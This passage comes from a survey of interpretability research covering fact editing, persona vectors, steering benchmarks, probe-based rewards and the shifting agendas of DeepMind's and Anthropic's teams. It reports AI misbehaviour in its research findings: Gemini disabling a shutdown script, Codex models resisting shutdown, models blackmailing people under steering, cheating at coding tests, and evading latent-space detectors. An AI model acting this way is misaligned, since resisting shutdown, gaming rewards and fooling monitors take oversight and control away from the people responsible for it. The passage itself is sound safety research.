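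Several facts about one subject cause the opposite problem, because they share a key. Editing a second fact about the Space Needle replaces the value the first edit wrote, and nothing in ROME's objective protects the first edit. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) proposes RoSE, a method for repeated edits to the same subject. On Llama-3.1-8B, RoSE beat the alternatives over runs of up to 20 edits, with an overall score of 67.3%, but its score fell to 59.2% after 40. On Qwen2.5-7B, it stayed ahead through all 40.

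### From 96% to 38.5%

Someone who corrects a model wants it to answer ordinary questions correctly. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six editing methods to correct a model's wrong answers to questions from three standard question-answering datasets. Earlier papers had reported success rates of about 96%, but the average in this study was 38.5% on Llama-2-7b-chat.

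Two methods, GRACE (1.2%) and WISE (21.6%), pull that average down. A corrected version of ROME scored 58.5%, much better than the average but no better than a finetuning method, which scored 61.1%. On the newer Llama-3-8b, ROME scored higher than finetuning, 69.1% to 56.0%.

To find out why the earlier figures were so high, Yang and colleagues changed one part of the test at a time. These are ROME's scores on 3,000 questions with Llama-3-8b:

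| Test | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Usual test from editing research | 98.5% |
| Add ordinary task instructions to the question | 93.0% |
| Let the model continue from its own words | 85.1% |
| Have a language model judge the answer, with no credit for partial matches | 78.3% |
| Let the model decide when to stop | 55.6% |

The third row removes teacher forcing, in which the tester supplies the correct words so far before the model predicts each new one. If the right answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model starts with "Albert", a test with teacher forcing replaces "Albert" with "Wilhelm" and has the model continue from there. Nobody can do that for a real user, because it requires knowing the answer.

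The last change had the largest effect. The earlier tests cut off each answer at the length of the correct one, which hid whatever the model wrote next. Edited models often kept repeating the answer or went on to contradict it. One was supposed to say that April Fools' Day ends at noon on April 1st, but wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". The edit had changed the fact in a narrow sense, since the right words came first. But ROME chooses v\* to make those words likely, without regard to what follows them, which may be why the rest of the answer goes wrong.

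### After a thousand edits

Facts change, so a company would have to keep editing its model. Each edit slightly changes the output for other subjects, and these changes accumulate. If each of 1,000 edits shifted a subject's output by 1% of the size of a typical edit, in random directions, the total shift would be about 32% of the size of a typical edit (1% × √1,000). If the shifts were all in the same direction, the total would be ten times the size of a typical edit.

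After Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another, ROME's success rate was 0.1% on all three models they tested, and it scored at most 2.8% on unrelated questions. GRACE, which stores its edits outside the original weights, scored 100% on unrelated questions but had corrected almost nothing. Finetuning kept 40.5% of its edits on average but badly damaged unrelated answers. When the researchers made 100 edits in five batches with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that can change many facts at once, each new batch erased part of the earlier ones.

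Later methods have improved on this, and the most recent paper explains part of the problem. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared making edits one after another with making them all at once. On CounterFact with a version of Llama 3, both MEMIT and the newer AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000 successive edits, and the model lost its general language ability as well as the edits. Calculating a single update for all the facts together still worked at 10,000 edits.

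Liu and colleagues then derived a way to edit one fact at a time and still reach the same weights as the single update. Rearranged slightly, their rule is

W_new = W + λ₁(v − Wk)kᵀA⁻¹

Here k and v are the new fact's key and value, and v − Wk is the error that the current weights make on it. The matrix A combines the keys of the knowledge to be preserved with those of every edit so far, including the new one, and λ₁ sets how much the edits count. MEMIT leaves the earlier edits out of this matrix, so it doesn't limit how much a new edit disturbs them. Liu and colleagues also calculated an upper limit on the size of the weights. This limit rises in proportion to the number of edits for methods like MEMIT and logarithmically for methods like AlphaEdit, but stays constant for their own method. This matches the order in which the methods fail, although an upper limit can't prove that growing weights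 caused the failures.

If rounding errors stay small, this removes the disadvantage of editing one fact at a time, but it doesn't make the edits better. Yang and colleagues also found that MEMIT worked best when it made all its edits at once, but in their more realistic test no method they tried in batches reached 30% after 1,000 edits. A method that reproduces the result of a single large update has the same weaknesses, including the failure to change facts that weren't listed among the edits.

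Other researchers correct a model's answers without changing its weights. Jung, Lee and Lim (2026), in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, describe LightEdit, which retrieves relevant facts, adds them to the user's question and makes the model's old answer less likely during generation. They report that it outperforms existing methods for long series of edits on three benchmarks. This approach requires no knowledge of where the model stores a fact, and it may well be enough for a company that only wants its assistant to name the current president.

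### Overriding a fact and removing it

Sometimes the old information must be removed, for example because it is private or dangerous. Overriding it is then not enough, and how the model recalls the fact matters much more. Shone and Dunlap traced facts through the neurons of language models and found that a model usually recalls a fact along several paths. They typically had to change many neurons before the model got the fact wrong, as you would expect if several layers contribute to an answer, as in the Space Needle example. This explains why deleting the most important component may have little effect.

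Their result is also encouraging because the neurons on these paths generally represented concepts related to the fact. Earlier researchers had seen that facts were spread over many neurons and feared that nobody could interpret those neurons. If the paths can be interpreted, an engineer may be able to find most of them and check what each contributes. Finding all of them is harder, since a path that does little now may matter once the others are removed, as with the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

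Unlearning, which aims to remove a whole subject from a model, presents the same difficulty on a larger scale. Most of the unlearning methods that Shone and Dunlap tested seemed only to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

An edit takes effect if it changes something that influences the output. Hase and colleagues showed that many layers meet this condition, including some that the model didn't rely on for the fact. Editing one of these layers is thus enough to make a model say "Paris" in reply to one question. For the change to hold when someone rewords the question, asks it in reverse or tries to recover the old answer, the edit has to address every path that still leads to "Seattle". Causal tracing wasn't designed to find every path, and doing so would help people editing models more than getting better at picking the strongest one.

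## Changing a model's character: persona vectors against prompting and training

Correcting a fact changes a model's answers to a few questions, but developers also want to change habits that affect almost every conversation, such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them when they are wrong. They can already do this by putting instructions in the prompt or training the model further. Editing the model's representations is worthwhile only if it works better than prompting and training, needs fewer resources or does something they can't.

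Turner and colleagues (2023) introduced activation addition, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction, now called a steering vector, to its activations while it generates text. Zou and colleagues (2023) used directions to control broad concepts such as honesty, and called their approach representation engineering. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced representation finetuning, which trains an edit to the activations and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. Orgad and colleagues say interpretability findings inspired this method, and describe it as an alternative to LoRA, a form of finetuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights.

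### Making a persona vector

Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) developed persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy, evil and a tendency to hallucinate (to present made-up claims as fact). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the method can start from nothing more than a description of the trait in ordinary language. The rest is automatic:

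1. A language model turns the description into opposed instructions, such as "flatter the user" and "be candid", and writes a set of questions.
2. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. A judge model discards answers that don't follow their instructions.
4. A program averages the activations at one layer over each set of answers and subtracts: v = h̄₊ − h̄₋, where h̄₊ comes from the answers that show the trait.

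The edit is h′ = h + αv. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it.

Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first is more active when an answer agrees more with the user, and the second is more active when its tone is more cheerful. If the sycophantic answers average (4, 3) and the others average (1, 1), then v = (3, 2). Applying the edit with α = −0.5 to an activation of (4, 3) gives (2.5, 2). The new answer should be less sycophantic, but it will also be less cheerful, because the sycophantic answers happened to be more cheerful than the others. Subtracting averages captures every difference between the two sets of answers, not just the trait the vector is named after.

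The method works only on a model that can act out the trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) looked for an "evil" vector in early versions of the open model OLMo-3 7B. After 4.2 billion tokens of training, the model's answers were still incoherent, and after 8.4 billion they were coherent but not evil, so neither version yielded a vector.

### Tracking a trait, flagging data and preventing a change

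To track a trait, one can measure how far an activation lies along the vector, s = h·v/‖v‖. In the example, the average sycophantic answer scores 5.0 and the average ordinary answer 1.4. Chen and colleagues found that the score just before the model answered helped predict how strongly the answer would show the trait. The score predicted this better when the prompt openly called for the trait than when the change was subtle. The score can also mislead, since an honest but very cheerful answer in the example, with activations (1, 4), scores 3.1.

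The same score can flag harmful training data. Researchers average the score over the answers in a dataset and subtract the average for the model's own answers to the same questions. Chen and colleagues found that a large difference predicted that finetuning on the data would strengthen the trait. This helps because harmful data may not resemble the trait they produce. For example, finetuning on mistaken medical answers, but not on correct ones, can bring out traits unrelated to medicine.

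In the third use, preventative steering, researchers add the vector for an unwanted trait during finetuning to keep the model from acquiring that trait. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes adding αv to the activations at every token and stopping when training ends. Suppose a model's score for a trait is 1 and fitting the training data requires a score of 5. Ordinary finetuning changes the weights until the model scores 5. If the vector raises the score by 4 during training, the weights don't have to change to raise it, and the score returns to 1 when the researchers remove the vector.

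Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, tested preventative steering while teaching Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended. Learning new facts tends to increase hallucinations because it can make a model more likely to state things it hasn't learned. They compared preventative steering with subtracting the vector after training, and adjusted both until hallucinations returned to their original level.

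| Method | New facts answered correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Before finetuning | about 6% |
| Finetuning alone | 93% |
| Finetuning, then subtracting the vector during use | 37% |
| Finetuning with preventative steering | 79% |

Subtracting the vector during use also substantially lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, whereas preventative steering left it intact. The loss of 14 points on new facts is still a drawback, since the training was meant to teach those facts.

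Chen and Arditi also applied preventative steering to harmless data. Sycophancy and hallucination scores, which started above zero, fell to about zero. This follows from the arithmetic above. If the data alone would not change the trait and the vector adds 1, training has to push the weights down by 1 to compensate, and the trait ends up below its starting level. A developer who meant only to prevent a change has therefore caused one, though it may be welcome.

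A prompt can have a similar effect. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes inoculation prompting, in which researchers trained a model on examples of cheating at coding tests, with prompts that asked it to cheat, and the model did not learn to cheat. The explanation is presumably much the same, since the prompt already elicits the behaviour and training therefore changes the weights less to produce it. A developer who can get this result by adding a sentence to the training prompts may not need a persona vector.

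### The costs that general tests miss

A stable MMLU score says little about safety. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, finetuned three models on data that taught them to hallucinate or to be sycophantic. They applied preventative steering at strengths from 0 to 3, then measured how often the models complied with harmful requests from HarmBench. These are the results for the hallucination vector:

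| Model | Hallucination score at strength 3 | Harmful requests that succeeded, without steering | The same, at strength 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

The hallucination vector affected refusals far more than hallucinations. Most of the change in refusals came at strengths of up to 1.25, where the hallucination score was still above 96% in every model. MMLU varied by at most 2.1 points in any series of runs, so someone who checked only general ability would have missed these effects.

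A plausible explanation is that the vector may partly represent answering rather than declining, since a model that hallucinates answers questions when it should say that it doesn't know. Training with the vector added would then make the finished model decline more often, including when the request is harmful. Tang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they point out that the hallucination data seem to have weakened refusals, so steering may mainly have undone that damage. The hallucination scores also started near their maximum, where a modest improvement might not show.

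In this case, the side effect happened to be beneficial. The sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent effects. On Llama, the success rate of HarmBench attacks rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while unsafe answers on another benchmark, XSTest, fell. On the larger Qwen model, unsafe answers on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%, while results on a third benchmark improved. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so some of the small differences may be noise, but the 17-point rise would be a serious problem if repeated runs confirmed it.

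These results look worse for preventative steering than Chen and Arditi's, partly because the tests differed. Chen and Arditi steered at every layer and taught the model true facts. Tang and colleagues steered at a single layer and used data chosen to produce the trait, which is harder to suppress when every training example demonstrates it. Their data raised the trait's score from 4–34% to 89–100%.

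Steering during use can be more destructive. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) used the persona-vector recipe for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B and compared it with asking the model to adopt each one. A judge model gave the answers a score out of 100 for how strongly they showed the behaviour.

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
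| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Types of person, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering works better for dispositions than for roles that require knowledge. Adding a "Marie Curie" vector may change the model's style without adding facts about her life to the answer.

The near-tie on personality overstates how well steering worked, because the judge scored relevance and coherence separately. Relevance averaged 44.0 under steering and at least 78.6 under prompting, while coherence averaged 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting. These averages cover all trials, so if they include the strongest settings, a user who chose a weaker one would lose less relevance and coherence. As α grew, the behaviour first became more pronounced, then faded as the text became incoherent.

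### AxBench: prompting wins

AxBench, which Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, made this kind of comparison much larger. It covers two layers in each of two Google models, the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, and takes its concepts from the published labels of SAE features. One task is to detect whether a text contains a concept, and the other is to make the model work the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions.

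A judge model gives each steered answer a score of 0, 1 or 2 for the concept, for fluency and for following the instruction. AxBench combines them with the harmonic mean:

rating = 3 / (1/concept + 1/fluency + 1/instruction)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give a rating of 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the rating zero. A fluent paragraph about baseball in reply to a request for a cake recipe is therefore rated zero. This sensible rule penalises exactly the failure that Bas and Novak found.

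Prompting steered models best, followed by finetuning. Of the methods that edit representations, only ReFT-r1, a form of representation finetuning that learns a single direction, was competitive with finetuning. The difference of averages, the method behind persona vectors, performed much worse, and SAE features did worse still. But the difference of averages was among the best methods for detecting concepts. A direction can therefore work well for recognising a concept but poorly for producing it, as one would expect if models don't always use the information that can be decoded from them.

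Concepts such as baseball are not character traits, so AxBench doesn't directly test persona vectors. But any claim that they are useful should still be judged against prompting, as in AxBench, because a prompt takes little effort to write. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) argues that this comparison is a little unfair because developers trained these models to follow instructions. But a company choosing a method has no reason to discount the advantage that this training gives prompting.

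### Choosing features by what they do

SAEs may have performed poorly mainly because of which features people chose. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, gave each feature two scores. The input score measures how well the texts that activate a feature match the words it points towards. The output score measures whether strengthening the feature makes the model produce those words. Features with high output scores steered much better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they looked relevant to the concept.

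A feature's description can be a poor guide to whether steering it will change a model's answer. In an example from Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, three features active on the prompt "What is the color of a sapphire?" had similar descriptions, and all seemed to represent blue. In each of ten such groups, only one feature changed the answer when researchers steered against it.

Jørgensen and Hansen report a stronger recovery for SAEs, though for a somewhat different reason. They labelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where people tag their own posts. A feature active mostly on posts tagged "baseball" got that label. They also kept only features with a reasonable output score. On Gemma 2 9B, steering with these features came close to AxBench's published result for LoRA but remained behind prompting.

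That comparison favors the SAEs. Prompting also did better with the new labels, which suggests that "baseball" is an easier target than many of the original ones. The LoRA result comes from the original labels. Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned the strength for each feature separately, whereas AxBench used one setting for all. Better evidence for the SAEs is that the features they selected steered more accurately than random ones even with the old labels. Surprisingly, dropping the output score from the selection made only a modest difference, so a feature's effect on output may matter less when the labels come from good data.

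They don't recommend steering for products, and call it an exercise in "controlled damage". They find it useful for checking feature labels. If strengthening a "baseball" feature makes the model write about baseball, the label describes more than a coincidence in one dataset.

Researchers can also steer a model through individual neurons. Shone and Dunlap used neurons to steer models as well as to detect misuse. Arora and colleagues found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a grammar task. This approach needs no learned dictionary, but a grammar task is a much narrower target than a character trait.

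Learned features and neurons may also differ less than they seem to. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin, 2026) studies transcoders, which resemble SAEs but imitate an MLP layer. In late layers, more than half of the feature activations came from features that closely matched a single neuron, so an engineer who steers with one of these features may in effect be steering with a neuron.

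### Rewarding a model for what a probe reads

Features can also supply the signal for training, which avoids the damage of pushing activations around during use. Goodfire's researchers did this to reduce hallucinations in Google's Gemma 3 12B. Checking factual claims normally takes a strong model with web search, which is too expensive to repeat for every answer in a long training run. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, therefore had Gemini 2.5 Pro check a limited number of answers and trained probes on Gemma's activations to imitate its verdicts. The system works as follows:

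1. One probe finds each factual claim in the model's answer, and a second estimates the chance that the model made it up.
2. If that chance is high, the model must decide whether to keep, retract or correct the claim.
3. A third or fourth probe scores the retraction or correction.
4. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely.

The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of those 58 percentage points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer mistakes to begin with and 13 from fixing or retracting claims. The other 35 came from inserting the corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which apparently made the rest of the answer more careful. With the same probes and inserted corrections but no training, the original model produced roughly 31% fewer hallucinations, more than half of the complete system's reduction.

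The probes made the training affordable. Prasad and colleagues estimate that the first 300 steps would have cost about $344,000 using Gemini with web search, compared with about $3,800 using the probes. When the researchers generated 256 possible corrections, choosing the best with the probes also gave a success rate nearly 15 points higher than asking Gemma to grade itself.

The trained model kept most of its general ability. Its MMLU score fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, and its scores on nine other benchmarks changed by at most one point. It made an average of 63.4 factual claims per answer, almost the same as the original model's 63.6, so it did not reduce its errors simply by saying less. Gemini rated the trained model's answers better in 50.9% of 1,000 blind comparisons.

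### Training against a detector

When a probe supplies the reward, a model can earn it by telling the truth, but it might also learn to represent false claims so that the probe classifies them as true. The developers would then have a model that still hallucinates and a detector that no longer works. This would be expensive and inconvenient in the case of hallucinations, but losing a deception detector this way could remove one of the few warnings available.

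There is good reason to take this seriously. *Obfuscated activations bypass LLM latent-space defenses* (Bailey et al., 2024) showed that people who optimise against such detectors can get past them. Google's misuse probes also missed many attacks rewritten as stories. But these examples involve attackers who choose what a model reads, and training puts a different sort of pressure on a model.

Prasad and colleagues designed their system to make evasion harder. The reward probes run on the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the new model's text. The new model therefore has to write something that the frozen copy represents as a good correction, and can't raise its reward by rearranging its own representations. The reward also includes measures of clarity and relevance, which discourage strange text that happens to score well on the probes.

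In their experiment, the model seems to have learned the intended behaviour. Gemini checked claims with web search and found more successful corrections as training went on. If the model had only learned to raise the probes' scores, this improvement would not have appeared. The probes also ranked corrections about equally well when run on the trained model's own activations, so training had not disrupted the information they relied on.

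This is encouraging evidence from a fairly easy case. Training lasted 360 steps, and Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that more optimisation might change the result. Gemini also provided the labels for the probes, so an error that Gemini failed to detect could earn a reward and then pass the final evaluation. The researchers checked samples by hand, which reduces this risk but would probably miss rare kinds of mistake.

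The researchers never rewarded the model for changing the scores of the probes that find hallucinations, and those probes remained useful. In the version with inserted corrections, 85% of the claims the probes flagged were false, though they caught only 56% of the false claims. Keeping some detectors out of training is a sensible precaution, but it protects less than it might appear to, because detectors built from the same activations and labels can share weaknesses.

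### When the edit works and the label is wrong

Whether a vector represents hallucination, willingness to answer or some mixture matters because developers use the label to decide what else to test. A developer who believes that a vector controls hallucination will check facts and general knowledge, but may not think to check refusals. If the model is used only in ways that someone has tested, it is reasonable to care only about whether hallucinations become rarer.

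A vector that mixes traits can also fail when one trait appears without the other. In the two-neuron example, subtracting the "sycophancy" vector helps with cheerful flattery. But a solemn answer that agrees with everything, with activations (4, 0), scores only 3.3, compared with 5.0 for the usual cheerful kind. A system that steers only when the score exceeds 4 would not correct the solemn answer, even though solemn flattery may be more persuasive.

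If developers use the same vector to edit a model and to check the edit, it is hard to notice that the vector represents the wrong trait. Adding αv changes the score s by exactly α‖v‖, whatever v represents, so a negative α always appears to reduce the trait at that layer. Even if v represented only cheerfulness, the monitor would still show less sycophancy. Developers can avoid this by testing the edited model's answers on several safety benchmarks, as Tang and colleagues recommend, and by comparing the results with those from a random vector of the same size.

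## Two laboratories change what their interpretability teams are for

A steering vector can reduce hallucinations even if its label is wrong, so a research team has to decide how much accurate labels matter compared with results. Two well-known teams have publicly changed their minds about this. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks, and Anthropic's team announced a similar shift on 3 December 2026.

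### DeepMind: pick a problem and measure progress on it

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda and seven colleagues, sets a new aim for Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which now works on particular problems that stand in the way of a good outcome from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people. Wiblin had already reported, in his introduction to an 80,000 Hours interview with Nanda, that Nanda thought the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead.

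The team was disappointed by what reverse-engineering had achieved, including its own work. When researchers made SAEs larger, they kept finding new concepts in what they had previously counted as error. Models also compensate for damage, as GPT-2 does with its backup heads, and this makes causal experiments hard to interpret. The most important behaviour now often involves long chains of thought and tool use, which most existing methods handle badly.

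Meanwhile, models had begun to behave in ways worth investigating. The team's main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which steering the model against evaluation awareness raised its rate of misaligned behaviour in tests from 0% to about 8%. Anthropic's researchers understood very little of what was happening inside the model, and their best steering vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

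The DeepMind team organises its research around proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks chosen because success at them should be convincing evidence of progress towards a larger goal. For example, one goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when tested. Nobody can experiment on those models yet, so the proxy task is to suppress evaluation awareness in a current model.

By that standard, the team thinks it spent much of 2024 measuring the wrong thing. It had judged SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed activations from a given number of features, but nobody could say what a lower error meant unless it reached zero. The team learned more by comparing SAEs with simple probes.

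It also recommends trying the simplest method first, even one that doesn't examine the model's internals. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved maths problems and ran a command to get each new one. The researchers warned the model that running the command would shut it down before it had finished them all, but they left the shutdown script where the model could disable it. The model sometimes disabled the script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown.

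Gemini's chain of thought suggested that the model was confused, rather than trying to preserve itself, because it could not both finish the maths and allow the shutdown. When the researchers wrote in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, Gemini complied every time. They did not go on to use any of their more complicated tools.

The result is good evidence that the model was confused, since that hypothesis predicted which change would work. It is weaker evidence against a preference for staying on, because a model with a mild preference might also obey the clearer instruction. In follow-up work by Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with that instruction. The DeepMind team could not investigate why, because it had no access to those models' internals.

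The programme still includes basic science. Researchers may follow their curiosity for a set period, ideally about two weeks, and should then look for a prediction that could prove them wrong. One project compared a reasoning model with the base model it was trained from. The two models' predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those where the reasoning model began with "Wait" and went back over its work. Given the "Wait", the base model could continue fairly well by itself.

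The researchers guessed that training had mostly taught the model when to backtrack, rather than how. They tested this explanation with a proxy task in which the base model wrote the answers and the reasoning model only decided when to steer it into backtracking. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

### Anthropic: models that write down less of what they think

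In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes Anthropic's earlier agenda as an attempt to understand models fully by dividing them into interpretable components and explaining how they interact. Over the past year, the team has moved towards research that it expects to help safety work immediately or within six to 18 months.

One reason is that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic also needs to explain past misbehaviour, such as its models' attacks on real computer systems, and wants to anticipate how training will affect the alignment of later models.

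The team is keeping some basic science, including research on how models think and how they generalise from their training, and is still developing methods. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improvement to the Jacobian lens, a tool for reading concepts from a model's intermediate layers. The original lens estimates how small changes in a layer's activations affect later computation and averages these estimates over many positions in a text, but some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average. The new version groups similar activations, makes a separate estimate for each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, though they present the work as preliminary.

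Both teams want their work to be useful, but they differ on when and to whom. Google DeepMind studies current models mainly as stand-ins for future ones. It wants results within about ten years and gives extra weight to the possibility that AGI arrives in two to five. Much of Anthropic's new work concerns models that people are using now, and its researchers can investigate a real incident by studying the model involved directly.

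They also use measurable tasks differently. According to the DeepMind team, Lindsey finds such tasks helpful as a final check but not much help during the research. The evaluation-awareness work began when his team wondered what would happen if it steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, and found that the model blackmailed people more often. Searching for the vector that produced the most blackmail would have been a mistake, because that vector might have just represented blackmail. Measuring how often the model mentioned a test would not have been enough either, since several vectors stopped the mentions without increasing blackmail.

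That is a good argument for exploring before choosing a measure. The DeepMind team accepts that this approach worked for Lindsey, but attributes his success partly to good judgement and partly to early access to new models and private training data. Someone with neither could spend months finding nothing. Few people outside these companies can test the advice, because they don't have access to the most powerful models.

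The two teams also differ on the chain of thought. DeepMind's researchers recommend reading it early and no longer believe that looking at internals is inherently more rigorous. Lindsey expects written reasoning to become less informative. Both can be right, since reading it takes little effort and is still a sensible first step, although finding nothing suspicious there is less reassuring than it used to be. The Gemini investigation would have been much harder if the model's confusion had not appeared in its written reasoning.

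### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao of OpenAI's interpretability team replied to the pragmatic view within days, in a personal capacity. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he compares pragmatic methods to looking for a bug by printing a few of a program's values. Each attempt reveals a little, and the programmer can piece together a misleading picture. A debugger, which shows the program's state as it runs, often exposes several false assumptions at once. Gao argues that fully understanding a model should help in the same way, most of all when its behaviour fits several explanations, for example when it may be scheming.

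He also argues that AGI will probably look very different from current models, so a safety method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. Researchers who know why it works would have a better chance of predicting which changes will break it.

Gao argues that ambitious research can measure its progress. Researchers can replace a feature's activations with ones predicted from its description and check whether the model still performs well, as Goodfire later did with individual neurons. They can also test an explanation of a circuit by causal scrubbing, which replaces activations in ways that should make no difference if the explanation is right. Gao says that every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures researchers can devise, so they have to use weaker ones. The strictest measures leave plenty of room for improvement, but they can't show which method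 is closest to succeeding.

Weaker measures do show progress. The heads in the GPT-2 name circuit have 1,664 channels in total, whereas Gao's team has explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison favours the new method, because the team trained new models to be easier to interpret. Gao thinks the approach could be extended to existing models, and he hopes for a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1. He accepts that the current method can't scale to the most capable models, but expects small models to reveal patterns that later methods can use.

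A commenter on Gao's post made a more basic objection, that nobody could hold all the detail of a large model in their head. Even answering one question with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model overturned the answer, which is the completeness problem again. The commenter asked why Gao called the programme ambitious rather than pragmatic if he would settle for answers that are merely more robust. The objection seems right about certainty, but it does little to weaken Gao's debugger argument, because a debugger is useful even to programmers who never understand the whole program.

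Another commenter defended ambitious work because pragmatic methods may stop working once developers train a model against the warning signals these methods detect. If developers understood why the model behaves badly, they might be able to correct the cause instead.

### Research without a known use

In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, someone called Richard raised a different objection, arguing that it is almost impossible to say in advance how the most important discoveries will be useful. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the effects of their theories before developing them, and might never have developed them if they had considered only plans likely to be useful within ten years. Asking every project to explain its impact could therefore exclude the ones that matter most.

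*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, by Chris Potts, lists several modest examples of interpretability findings that later became useful. The discovery of induction heads, which help a model continue a pattern it has seen earlier in the text, led to better state space models, an alternative to the transformer. The discovery of register tokens, which give an image model extra space for its computations, improved vision transformers. Both findings made models more capable, but they don't show that curiosity-driven research is an efficient way to make models safer.

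Newton and Darwin are also a biased sample, because few people remember the curious researchers who found nothing. A reply to Richard pointed out that most progress comes from small improvements. The DeepMind team concedes that open-ended research may produce the largest breakthroughs and wants some of the field to continue it, though its own members disagree about how much to do. Its claim is about which project the next researcher should choose. It thinks too many researchers already prefer basic science because they enjoy it, but admits that it finds it hard to judge how many are pursuing full reverse-engineering.

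So the disagreement is partly about how to divide effort between the approaches, which neither side can settle by argument alone. But the long neglect of single neurons shows the risk of too many people pursuing the same approach.

### Two scoreboards

In May 2026 the blogger yogesh argued in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that pragmatic interpretability combines the disadvantages of two better programmes. Research can be judged by what it teaches researchers about a model or by whether it improves a chosen measure. Work on internals takes extra effort, but researchers then compare it with simple methods that don't need that effort. Over time, the projects that beat the simple methods survive, whether or not anyone learned anything from them.

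This is a real risk, because an explanation can be correct without being useful for a task. GPT-2 small seems to represent the position of the repeated name, though no company needs that feature to get a name out of a language model. A method that loses to prompting isn't worth using for that task, but the feature it finds may still be faithful.

The DeepMind team partly answers this by separating projects that contribute a method from projects that contribute understanding. It considers comparison with simple methods crucial only for the former. An explanation can meet the standard for understanding by correctly predicting the result of an experiment, as the "Wait" hypothesis did. But the team also says that most of interpretability's contributions to safety are about methods, and it is sceptical of small models like GPT-2. Researchers may therefore choose what to work on by the standard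 for methods, even if the two standards remain formally separate.

According to yogesh, NLAs fail on both, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of the explanation, and the explanation may describe thoughts the model never had. The criticism is accurate, but the conclusion is too strong, since an NLA helped Anthropic's auditors find faulty training data, and they could confirm the fault without trusting the NLA.

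### Judging research by the decisions it enables

Orgad and colleagues propose a standard between the two positions. They call interpretability work actionable if it leads people to make decisions, outside interpretability research, that they would not otherwise have made. They assess such work by how precisely the researchers specify the decision (concreteness), from "could inform safety research" to full instructions, and by how well the researchers show that the decision achieves something (validation).

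They rate methods for editing facts high on both and the GPT-2 name circuit low on both, though they don't mean the low rating as a criticism. The idea that MLP layers store keys and values also scored low when Geva and colleagues proposed it in 2021, because it came with no specific recommendation for action. Researchers later built editing methods on it, so a funder who had rejected everything with a low score would have rejected the idea behind one of the field's more practical results.

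They complain that researchers have little incentive to take the next step. Conferences accept papers on new methods without requiring an application, and reviewers may dismiss an application as mere engineering. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who criticised them as insufficiently actionable. That seems high for a workshop whose authors had presumably tried to be actionable, but the figure is difficult to interpret because a single critical reviewer was enough for a paper to count.

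Orgad and colleagues also argue that a successful application is evidence that a finding reflects the model's real behaviour. That evidence can be weak, however. In work on fact editing, a successful edit did not confirm where the model had stored the fact.

### Why a method works, and where it will stop

Joshi and colleagues focus on this gap between action and explanation. They regard causal inference as a complement to the pragmatic approach, because it can help specify when success on a proxy should carry over to other conditions. They distinguish three kinds of claim, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as their example:

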